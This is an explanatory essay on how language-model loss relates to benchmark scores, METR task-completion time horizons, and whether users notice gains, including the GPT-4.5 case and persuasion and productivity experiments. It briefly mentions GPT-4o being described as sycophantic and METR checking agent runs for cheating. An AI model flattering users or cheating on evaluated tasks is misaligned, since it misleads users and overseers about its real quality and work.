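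The correspondence between loss and ability may not be exact. Zhao and colleagues' single-layer models added numbers of familiar length perfectly but failed on longer ones, so low loss on familiar data did not guarantee the more general ability. Even when larger networks shared the same design and data, only some runs learned it. The correspondence is probably closest for abilities that are often needed to predict the training text, because differences in those abilities affect the loss.

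Loss is of little help in predicting task scores across models from different developers, who use different training data. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, compared public models by their loss per character on the text of benchmark tasks. Models with the same loss had noticeably different scores on MMLU and BBH, a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. They also trained two series of models with the same design but different proportions of web text, code and mathematics. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and BBH.

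### What an average over all tokens hides

Most tokens are easy to predict, and a few hard ones make up much of the loss. *When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a 34-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The model's average loss was 1.44 nats, but half of the tokens had a loss below 0.61 nats, so the model gave them a probability of at least 54%. The worst 5% each had a loss of at least 5.57 nats, so they accounted for at least 19% of the total.

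Only some of the tokens that are hard for a model to predict are relevant to a particular task. Suppose that one token in a hundred is part of a calculation, and that a model's probability of getting such tokens right rises from 0.80 to 0.99 while its predictions for all other tokens stay the same. Its score on ten-token answers rises from 11% to 90%, while its average loss falls by 0.002 nats, or about 0.1% of Chinchilla's loss.

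Ge and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each token a weight that reflects how much it matters for a given task. They work in three steps, which they repeat:

1. A language model with an added scoring layer assigns a weight to each token in a small set of texts.
2. For each of the models under study, they compute the weighted average loss and fit a sigmoid curve that turns it into a benchmark score.
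3. They adjust the scoring layer so that the predicted scores come closer to the real ones.

They tried this on more than 50 public models, learning the weights from the smaller models in each family and testing the predictions on the larger ones. They report mean squared errors of around 0.001, so a typical prediction was off by three points or somewhat more. Just 550 texts were enough, but they came from the benchmarks themselves, so the method partly measures test performance directly instead of deriving it from ordinary text.

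Hu and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the loss on general web text. They trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores from its scores early in training and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens. The forecasts were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves, although the network used data from only the first fifth of each training run. They also trained one version on the earlier scores and the average probability, and another on the earlier scores alone, with no information about loss. The version with the average did worse on eight of ten standard tasks, apparently because averaging had removed most of what was useful for the forecast. Nearly all the models had between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the largest models.

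Average loss can also get worse while a model gets better. Guo and colleagues trained some copies of their story model to imitate only the original's five most likely next tokens. These copies gave too little probability to rare words, which do occur, so their average loss rose to 1.71 nats, but their median loss fell from 0.61 to 0.53. Another language model rated their stories 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the original's 2.01. The difference is tiny, but the higher average loss had clearly not ruined the stories.

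Loss can also rise faster than the error rate during fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 120 invented facts, with 12 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average loss on new questions about those facts rose by 60%, but its error rate rose only from 12% to 15%. The model had become very confident in its answers, so each wrong one added far more to the loss.

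Guo and colleagues trained models from scratch in the ordinary way, using two sizes, three learning rates and different lengths of training. Across these models, average loss had a correlation of −0.98 with the judge's ratings, as strong as that of median loss. Average loss is therefore most useful for comparing models trained in the same way on the same data. It is much less reliable when training improves predictions of some tokens at the expense of others, as fine-tuning often does.

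### Why scores look flat, then steep, then flat again

Researchers can also relate task scores directly to compute, without using the loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) does this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. Each family of models has its own curve, because some developers produce more capable models than others with the same compute.

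Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer could realistically reach after post-training with a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected results for about 5,000 public models and evaluated over 2,000 more themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a sigmoid to the score that only the best 2% of models with similar compute exceed. With 10^24 FLOP, the attainable scores were:

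| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Examination questions, harder than MMLU | 56% |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems in a mathematics collection | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such curves last by fitting them to the models of one period and comparing them with the models of the next. The share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks. Newer models kept scoring above the curve on the mathematics problems, so the attainable score at a given amount of compute was rising. This also happened on IFEval, to a lesser extent.

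Before post-training, larger models often scored lower than smaller ones. The best post-trained models improved much more consistently with compute, which suggests that raw scores often understate the abilities that post-training can bring out. The raw models were close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. The models came from many developers and differed in much more than compute, so the curves show what people achieved with a given compute budget but don't prove that compute caused those results.

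When task score is a sigmoid function of loss, a steady fall in loss produces uneven gains in score. The next table shows this for the invented test from the discussion of forecasts, using losses predicted from the published Chinchilla constants.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.39 | 25% |
| 1/100 | 2.18 | 25% |
| 1/10 | 2.04 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.94 | 48% |
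| 10 | 1.86 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.81 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 89% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss the most, by 0.21 nats, but the score doesn't visibly change. The tenfold increase from Chinchilla's level lowers the loss only a third as much but adds 24 points to the score. Someone who followed only the scores would conclude that scaling had failed, then that it had produced a breakthrough, and then that it was reaching its limit, although the loss followed the same law throughout.

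The curve has this shape because questions differ in difficulty. At the low end, nearly all of them are too hard for the model, so it guesses. In the middle, many are just easy enough or slightly too hard, so a small improvement changes many answers. Near the top, the model has few questions left to get right, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. The score jumps if the questions are about equally difficult, because the model becomes able to answer them at about the same time, and rises gradually if their difficulty varies widely.

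Forecasts are also least reliable at the low end. On a 200-question test, chance alone moves a guessing model's score by about three points in either direction, so the 29% in the third row would be hard to distinguish from guessing. A forecaster with only the first three rows couldn't tell whether the score would soon rise sharply or stay flat.

How much better one model looks than another therefore depends on where the test's steep part lies. A model might score near the top of a test of easy questions and just above the bottom of a test of research problems, and a tenfold increase in compute would hardly change either score. The same increase could add 20 points or more on a test of intermediate difficulty.

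## Why small gains in accuracy lengthen the tasks a model can finish

A model that gets 99% of short questions right can gain at most one percentage point on a test made of them. But if a task requires it to get 100 such steps right in a row, it succeeds only 37% of the time. With 99.5% accuracy on each step, it would succeed 61% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues from this arithmetic that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

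### The formula

As with answers of several tokens, a model that gets every step right with the same probability p, independently of the others, completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. If it never repairs an error, the longest task it completes with probability s is the one for which p^t = s. Taking logarithms gives t ln p = ln s, so

t = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy on each step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability |
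|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 5 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 693 | 223 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length. A test of 1,000 single steps would barely register the difference, because the two models would make about ten and five mistakes, and chance could easily produce such a gap. (Users benefit only if they hand over tasks that long, as the next section discusses.)

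When accuracy is high, the 50% length is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The length rises steeply on a plot against accuracy, although it is only inversely proportional to the error rate. Starting from an accuracy of 0.995, doubling the length requires 0.9975, and doubling it again requires 0.99875. Sinha and colleagues point out that task length can therefore grow exponentially while each gain in step accuracy is smaller than the last. The formula doesn't predict whether the error rate will keep halving or what resources each halving will require.

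### A running sum

To measure how long models can keep going, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. They tested seven models from the public Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

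All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect in the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 0.99 per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point, and one with an accuracy of about 0.955 would have taken 15. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones. The gains from size did not seem to shrink, although each family had only three or four sizes to compare. The models could easily look up a number or add two numbers over many turns, but they struggled when they also had to keep track of the total.

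### Errors that lead to more errors

The models also became less accurate in later turns. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its last total, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the mistakes in it.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the models' previous answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to pre-training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely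 to continue with more of them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate over 100 turns of correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Thinking, or writing out reasoning before answering, removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns helped a model that did not think, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on the deleted turns. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well because the checking filled the context window and introduced new errors.

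Thinking also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reliably add more than six numbers. For models that think, Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest sum each got right at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows the step accuracy calculated from this length with the formula.

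| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied accuracy on each step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

All four models would most likely get full marks on a test of 100 single steps, although GPT-5 could handle a sum 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. Sinha and colleagues present the results as observations about models from 2025, and say that further training on such tasks might change them.

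### Where the assumptions fail

Real tasks break the formula's assumptions in several ways, and the effects don't all go in the same direction. The next table uses invented figures to show one change at a time, starting from an accuracy of 0.99.

| Change | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Accuracy is 0.999 on half of the tasks and 0.981 on the other half | 115 |
| The agent repairs nine out of ten errors | 693 |
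| The error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step | 29 |
| One step in the task succeeds only 60% of the time | 19 |

When errors cluster in certain tasks, the formula underestimates the length of task a model can finish, just as it underestimates scores on long answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that fit this pattern for coding agents working on the company's own research. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools over many steps.) In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If tasks twice as long had twice as many equal steps, the success rate for tasks of four to eight hours would be 46% squared, or 21%, but it was 35%. In March, the rate for the shorter tasks was 23%, which would imply 5% for the longer ones, but the rate for those was 13%.

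The type of work probably explains part of this, since monitoring a training run can take hours without being difficult. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

Repairing errors also lets an agent finish longer tasks. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 71 research and engineering tasks in which agents test their work and revise it. The average score rose from 38.3 out of 100 early in the runs to 44.9 at the end. Each score is that of the best solution so far, so a failed attempt uses up time but doesn't lower the score. Models with similar early scores sometimes finished with very different ones, as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did in formal mathematics, so a shorter test would have missed the difference. But the returns to revision shrank. On average across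 tasks, 83% of models improved in the first interval, compared with 48% in the last.

Self-conditioning makes the formula overestimate the length of task a model can finish, at least for models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. To see whether self-conditioning also happens outside the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test, but such judgments are subjective.

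Differences in difficulty between steps also shorten the tasks a model can finish, because every run has to get past the hardest step. If the model succeeds at that step less than half the time, improving the easy steps can't raise the success rate for the whole task to 50%. A project with 200 routine steps and one that takes an original idea may therefore stay below 50% however reliable the routine work becomes. The steps aren't fixed either, since an agent can choose a plan with fewer or easier ones.

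### METR's time horizon

The most widely used measure of the length of tasks that models can finish comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures length in human working time instead of steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

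METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR checks the results for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate as a function of human time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

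A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded values:

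| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The doubling time for task length depends on the period measured. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was seven months for models released since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put it at 89 days since 2024. Poleg reports that METR's results file from April 2026 gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023.

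By then METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model fails enough of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

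METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on LessWrong, gave the same rate earlier in the year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

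The update also includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Half the time or four times in five

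In METR's estimates from February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and about one hour at 80%, a ratio of about 14. If every task were a chain of equal, independent steps, the ratio would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or 3.1, for every model. (METR corrected an error in its method in March, and Lee's figure of 12 hours is from after the correction.)

Results on individual tasks help explain the gap. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step had the same, independent chance of success, six attempts per task would produce all successes or all failures on only 3 to 7% of these tasks. Much of the uncertainty in a 50% horizon is therefore about which tasks the model can do, and retrying a failed task often won't help.

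For work that must be reliable, the horizon is therefore likely to be much shorter than the headline 50% figure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

### How far to trust the hours

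The growth rate of the horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

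Equal multiples of human time also do not add equal difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot* raises a related worry that, because of the logistic curve itself, a model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. Fithian's results suggest that the shape of the curve does matter, at least for the shorter horizons.

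METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are well specified, a program can score them, and the people who set the times had little prior knowledge of the project. In a list of differences from real tasks, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR notes that mistakes have serious consequences in very few of its tasks. Work in which a single error does lasting damage better fits the formula's assumption that errors are never repaired, so the horizon for such work is probably shorter.

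In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Some of the difference arises because employees who know a project work faster than METR's contractors would, so the same task counts as shorter. Naam estimates that this effect is up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of at least three or four unexplained.

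Horizons also vary between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### From loss to step accuracy

Sinha and colleagues compared models by size, and METR compared them by release date. Neither measured how step accuracy changes with pre-training loss, so it is only an inference that a lower loss makes each step more accurate and therefore lengthens the tasks a model can finish.

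The growth in time horizons doesn't fit the simplest model, in which the error rate on each step falls in proportion to the reducible loss. In that model, each doubling of task length would take about a hundred times the compute, because halving the reducible loss takes that much under the published Chinchilla constants. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings, which would take about 10^15 times the compute. Training compute for leading models rose only about 125-fold over those three years, at the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates.

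Errors on the steps that matter may therefore have fallen much faster than the average loss, which is possible because these steps can make up a tiny share of all tokens. Or most of the gain may have come from other sources, such as thinking and other results of post-training. Human hours are also not a count of steps, so this calculation can't separate the explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to give the same post-training to models that differ only in pre-training, then measure each model's loss, step accuracy and task length.

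Some of the missing data may now be public. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pre-training perplexity had improved over time. Comparing those figures with the same models' time horizons would show whether the two improved together, but not how much of the longer horizon came from better prediction, because OpenAI was changing its post-training over the same years.

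## What users notice when a model improves

A model that can finish longer tasks looks better only to people who give it long tasks. Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.99 to 0.995 lifts the success rate on 100-step tasks from about 37% to 61%. On ten-step tasks, the rate rises only from about 90% to 95%, which a user might not notice for weeks.

Researchers have three main ways to find out how much improvement people perceive. They can ask people to choose between answers without telling them which model wrote each one, measure how different models affect people's work or opinions, or collect users' impressions.

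### What each measure misses

In a blind comparison, voters don't see the models' names, so reputation can't sway them. But they also don't see the price or how long the answer took, and many comparisons cover a single short exchange. People vote for the answer they like, which may not be the more accurate or useful one. Evaluators for Surge AI, a company that sells training data, slightly preferred GPT-4o to the later GPT-5. The company described GPT-4o as a sycophantic friend and GPT-5 as a polite professional, so manner may have mattered as much as ability.

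Experiments on work or opinions can detect gains that nobody notices. By surveying thousands of readers, researchers can find that one leaflet is slightly more persuasive than another, even if no single reader could tell. But researchers usually choose short, standard tasks that they can time and grade, and participants have little time to learn what a new model is good for.

Users' impressions come from real work over days or months and can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. But users know which model they are using and what it costs, and those with strong feelings are probably the most likely to write about it. Some complaints have little to do with the quality of the answers. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users objected because the change disrupted how they worked, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

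### From a win rate to a rating

The usual way to turn blind votes into a score is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model a rating R and assumes that the chance of a voter preferring A's answer to B's depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Solving for the difference gives

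R_A − R_B = 400 log₁₀ [p / (1 − p)]

where p is A's win rate. At a win rate of 57%, the odds are 57 to 43, or 1.33. The base-10 logarithm of 1.33 is about 0.122, and multiplying by 400 gives 49 points.

| Win rate | Odds | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 57% | 1.33 | 49 |
| 63.2% | 1.72 | 94 |
| 76% | 3.17 | 200 |
| 91% | 10.1 | 402 |

Rating differences add up, so if each new release beats the previous one 57% of the time, a release should beat the one two steps back 64% of the time and the one five steps back 80% of the time. This assumes that a single scale can describe the models, which fails if people prefer one model's jokes but another's legal summaries. The ratings also apply only to the kinds of prompts and voters that produced them.

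Very different improvements can produce the same win rate. A new model wins 57% of votes if it is slightly better on every prompt and voters pick it 57% of the time on each. It also wins 57% if voters always pick it on 14% of prompts, where it is plainly better, and split evenly on the rest, where it is no different. A user whose work falls within that 14% would then notice a large improvement that most other users would not see.

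### The GPT-4.5 case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, on 27 February 2025. Because OpenAI had not trained it to reason before answering, many people treated it as a test of what more pre-training alone could do.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had used GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release, wrote that it had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, in a post quoted at length in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. He said that, as a rule of thumb, each half step in GPT version numbers meant about ten times the compute. The rule failed for GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also reports estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, for instance from five times the parameters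 and twice the data, but notes that OpenAI had released no numbers to support them. Under the published Chinchilla constants, a tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4's level would lower the loss by about 2%.

Karpathy compared his experience of GPT-4.5 with a hackathon two years earlier, where he and others had looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed but were hard to find. GPT-4 was a little better at everything, including word choice, nuance, humour and knowledge of obscure subjects, as if each had improved by 20%. He felt the same about GPT-4.5. He did not expect progress in mathematics or code, where training a model to reason works better, so he focused on humour, creativity and general understanding.

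To let others judge, he posted five prompts on X with an answer from each model, and had people vote before he revealed which was which. The Investing.com article *GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the results:

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| Jokes in which the two models mock each other | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
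| A poem by a nostalgic, retired search engine | 35% |
| A to-do list for a black hole with impostor syndrome | 36% |

The older model won four of the five rounds. GPT-4.5's average share of 41% corresponds to a rating 63 points below the older model's. Karpathy was surprised, because he had found GPT-4.5's answers better in tone, cadence and creativity.

*Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own testers, by contrast, preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories, equivalent to Elo leads of about 48, 94 and 49 points. Even in GPT-4.5's strongest category, they preferred GPT-4o's answer more than a third of the time.

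The same announcement includes test scores, on which GPT-4.5's lead was often much larger:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, hard factual questions with short answers | 38.2% | 62.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| MMMLU, examination questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% |

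GPT-4.5 answered 37.1% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, against 61.8% for GPT-4o. This is a large gain in knowledge, but a user who asked for a poem about a search engine would not notice it. Some business users did notice an improvement. Box, a document management company, tested how well models extract information from legal contracts, using 17,000 fields from more than 510 contracts. GPT-4.5 got 19 percentage points more fields right than GPT-4o, according to a statement by Box's chief executive that Kowatek quotes. Box was about to offer GPT-4.5 to its customers, so it had a reason to publicize good results.

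Many published impressions were worse than these scores would suggest, and price was a large part of the reason. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists GPT-4o at $2.50 and $10, so the new model cost 30 times as much for input and 15 times as much for output. Willison also found it slow, with a simple drawing taking 112 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned on release day that the model "won't crush benchmarks", but said it was the first that felt like talking to a thoughtful person (Fortune, 2025). The AI critic Gary Marcus called it a "nothingburger", and a Wired reviewer wrote that only seasoned chatbot users might notice the gains.

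### How much the poll and the win rates prove

Karpathy's poll is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was worse. If each model had an even chance of winning each round, GPT-4.5 would have lost at least four of the five rounds 19% of the time. If most voters preferred its answers on 57% of all possible prompts, it would still win at most one of five rounds about 11% of the time. More voters would not have helped, because they would all have judged the same ten answers.

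All five prompts asked for humour or imaginative writing, where tastes differ and there is no correct answer. The voters also chose to take part, and people who follow an AI researcher on X may not judge writing as other users do. But Karpathy chose these prompts because he expected GPT-4.5 to do well on them, so the result still counts against his claim that the improvement was noticeable.

It is also unclear which older model was in the poll. Karpathy calls it GPT-4 in his post, while Willison says GPT-4o won the four rounds. GPT-4o came out more than a year after GPT-4 and improved on it in many respects, so if the poll used GPT-4o, voters weren't comparing models a full step apart. If GPT-4o had three times GPT-4's training compute (an invented figure), GPT-4.5 would have had only about 3.3 times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI's win rates have the same problem, and probably understate how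 much GPT-4.5 improved on the original GPT-4.

Post-training, by contrast, may have raised the win rates. OpenAI says that it developed new techniques for training larger models on data derived from smaller ones, and that these improved GPT-4.5's grasp of nuance and its conversation. Some of the 48 to 94 points may come from these techniques instead of the extra pre-training. OpenAI also chose the testers and the queries. The case shows that people can easily miss the benefit of a much larger model in short creative answers, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from scale.

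### Does scale make models more persuasive?

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of scale from reputation and price, and some also hold post-training constant. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages, each arguing for a position on one of ten US policy issues. They gave all the publicly available base models the same further training so that differences in post-training would not affect the comparison. They then randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a message by a model, one by a person, or nothing, and asked these participants how much they agreed with the position.

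A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest commercial models in the study, did not significantly outperform a model with 7 billion parameters.

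Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as sharply diminishing returns, which is right per parameter. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 takes 630 billion more. But the gain from each tenfold increase in parameters was steady. They tested whether a curve fit better than a straight line on a logarithmic scale and found no evidence that it did.

They still expected the gains to end soon, because the gains seemed to come from models getting better at writing coherent messages that stayed on topic and argued the intended side of the issue. They scored messages on this, which they call task completion, and on length, readability, and moral and emotional language. Only task completion reliably predicted persuasiveness, and once they accounted for it, the effect of model size was no longer significant. The commercial models already had perfect task completion,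 so making them larger could not improve it. This analysis was not part of the original plan, and because larger models also complete the task more often, the data can't fully separate the effect of size from that of task completion.

A later experiment suggests that the gains continued, at least in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared 17 models that spanned a factor of about 10,000 in effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 percentage points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), or about 6.4 points over the whole range. The 1.59 points are not directly comparable with the 2.9 points, because ten times the parameters can mean ten to a hundred times the compute, depending on how much the training data grow. The study also found that post-training may add more persuasion than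 scale does. Developers had already post-trained some of the models, which made the effect of scale among those models hard to isolate.

### Effects on people's work

In Merali's experiment with translators, tasks took about ten minutes without a model and just under seven with one. Ten times the compute reduced working time by another 12.3%, or 51 seconds. Few people would notice that saving without timing themselves, and it was much smaller than the saving from using a model at all.

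The saving also depended on how fast the translator was to begin with. Translators who were slower than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1% for each tenfold increase in compute, while faster ones saved 4.9%. A slower translator might well notice an upgrade that a faster colleague would not.

In Merali's later experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of newer models reduced working time by about 8%. Merali attributes 56% of this to compute and 44% to better algorithms, but the split is uncertain because chance could explain the measured effect of compute. That effect was a 6% reduction in working time for ten times the compute, or about a minute and a half on the average task, which took 26 minutes. The yearly improvement was 10.7% on analysis and writing tasks. It was 4.8% on tasks that required several steps with other software, where the plain chat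 window probably limited the models, and chance could explain that figure too.

The experiment also graded the work. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, and people who worked with them scored about 4.3. The strongest models scored 5 to 6 on their own, but people who worked with them also scored only about 4.3. A grade of 5 or more doubled the pay for the task, so participants with the strongest models could usually have earned more by submitting the model's complete answer unchanged. The result is consistent with many of them being unable to recognize an answer better than their own, but they may not have asked the model for a complete answer, or may have felt obliged to do the work themselves.

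Whether gains per tenfold increase in compute are shrinking therefore depends on the outcome:

| Outcome | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Steady or shrinking? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversation | 1.59 percentage points | Positive over a 10,000-fold range |
| Translators' working time | 12.3% less | Unknown, since the range was only slightly over a hundredfold |
| Other professionals' working time | about 6% less | Unknown, since chance could explain the effect |
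| Quality of their work with a model | none | No gain to shrink |

Merali got both estimates by fitting a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which assumes that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain and doesn't test whether it does. None of these studies shows that the gain per tenfold increase shrank, but the only evidence that it is steady comes from research on persuasion.

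### Why a real gain can go unnoticed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, consider perplexity more or less irrelevant to users. They argue that users care about whether a larger model gains new abilities. This fits the reaction to GPT-4.5, which was better at many things but didn't let most people do anything new. But "irrelevant" is too strong, because loss falls as compute grows, and the experiments on persuasion and translation found that models trained with more compute had larger effects on people. Users can benefit from a better model even when it doesn't make any single new task possible.

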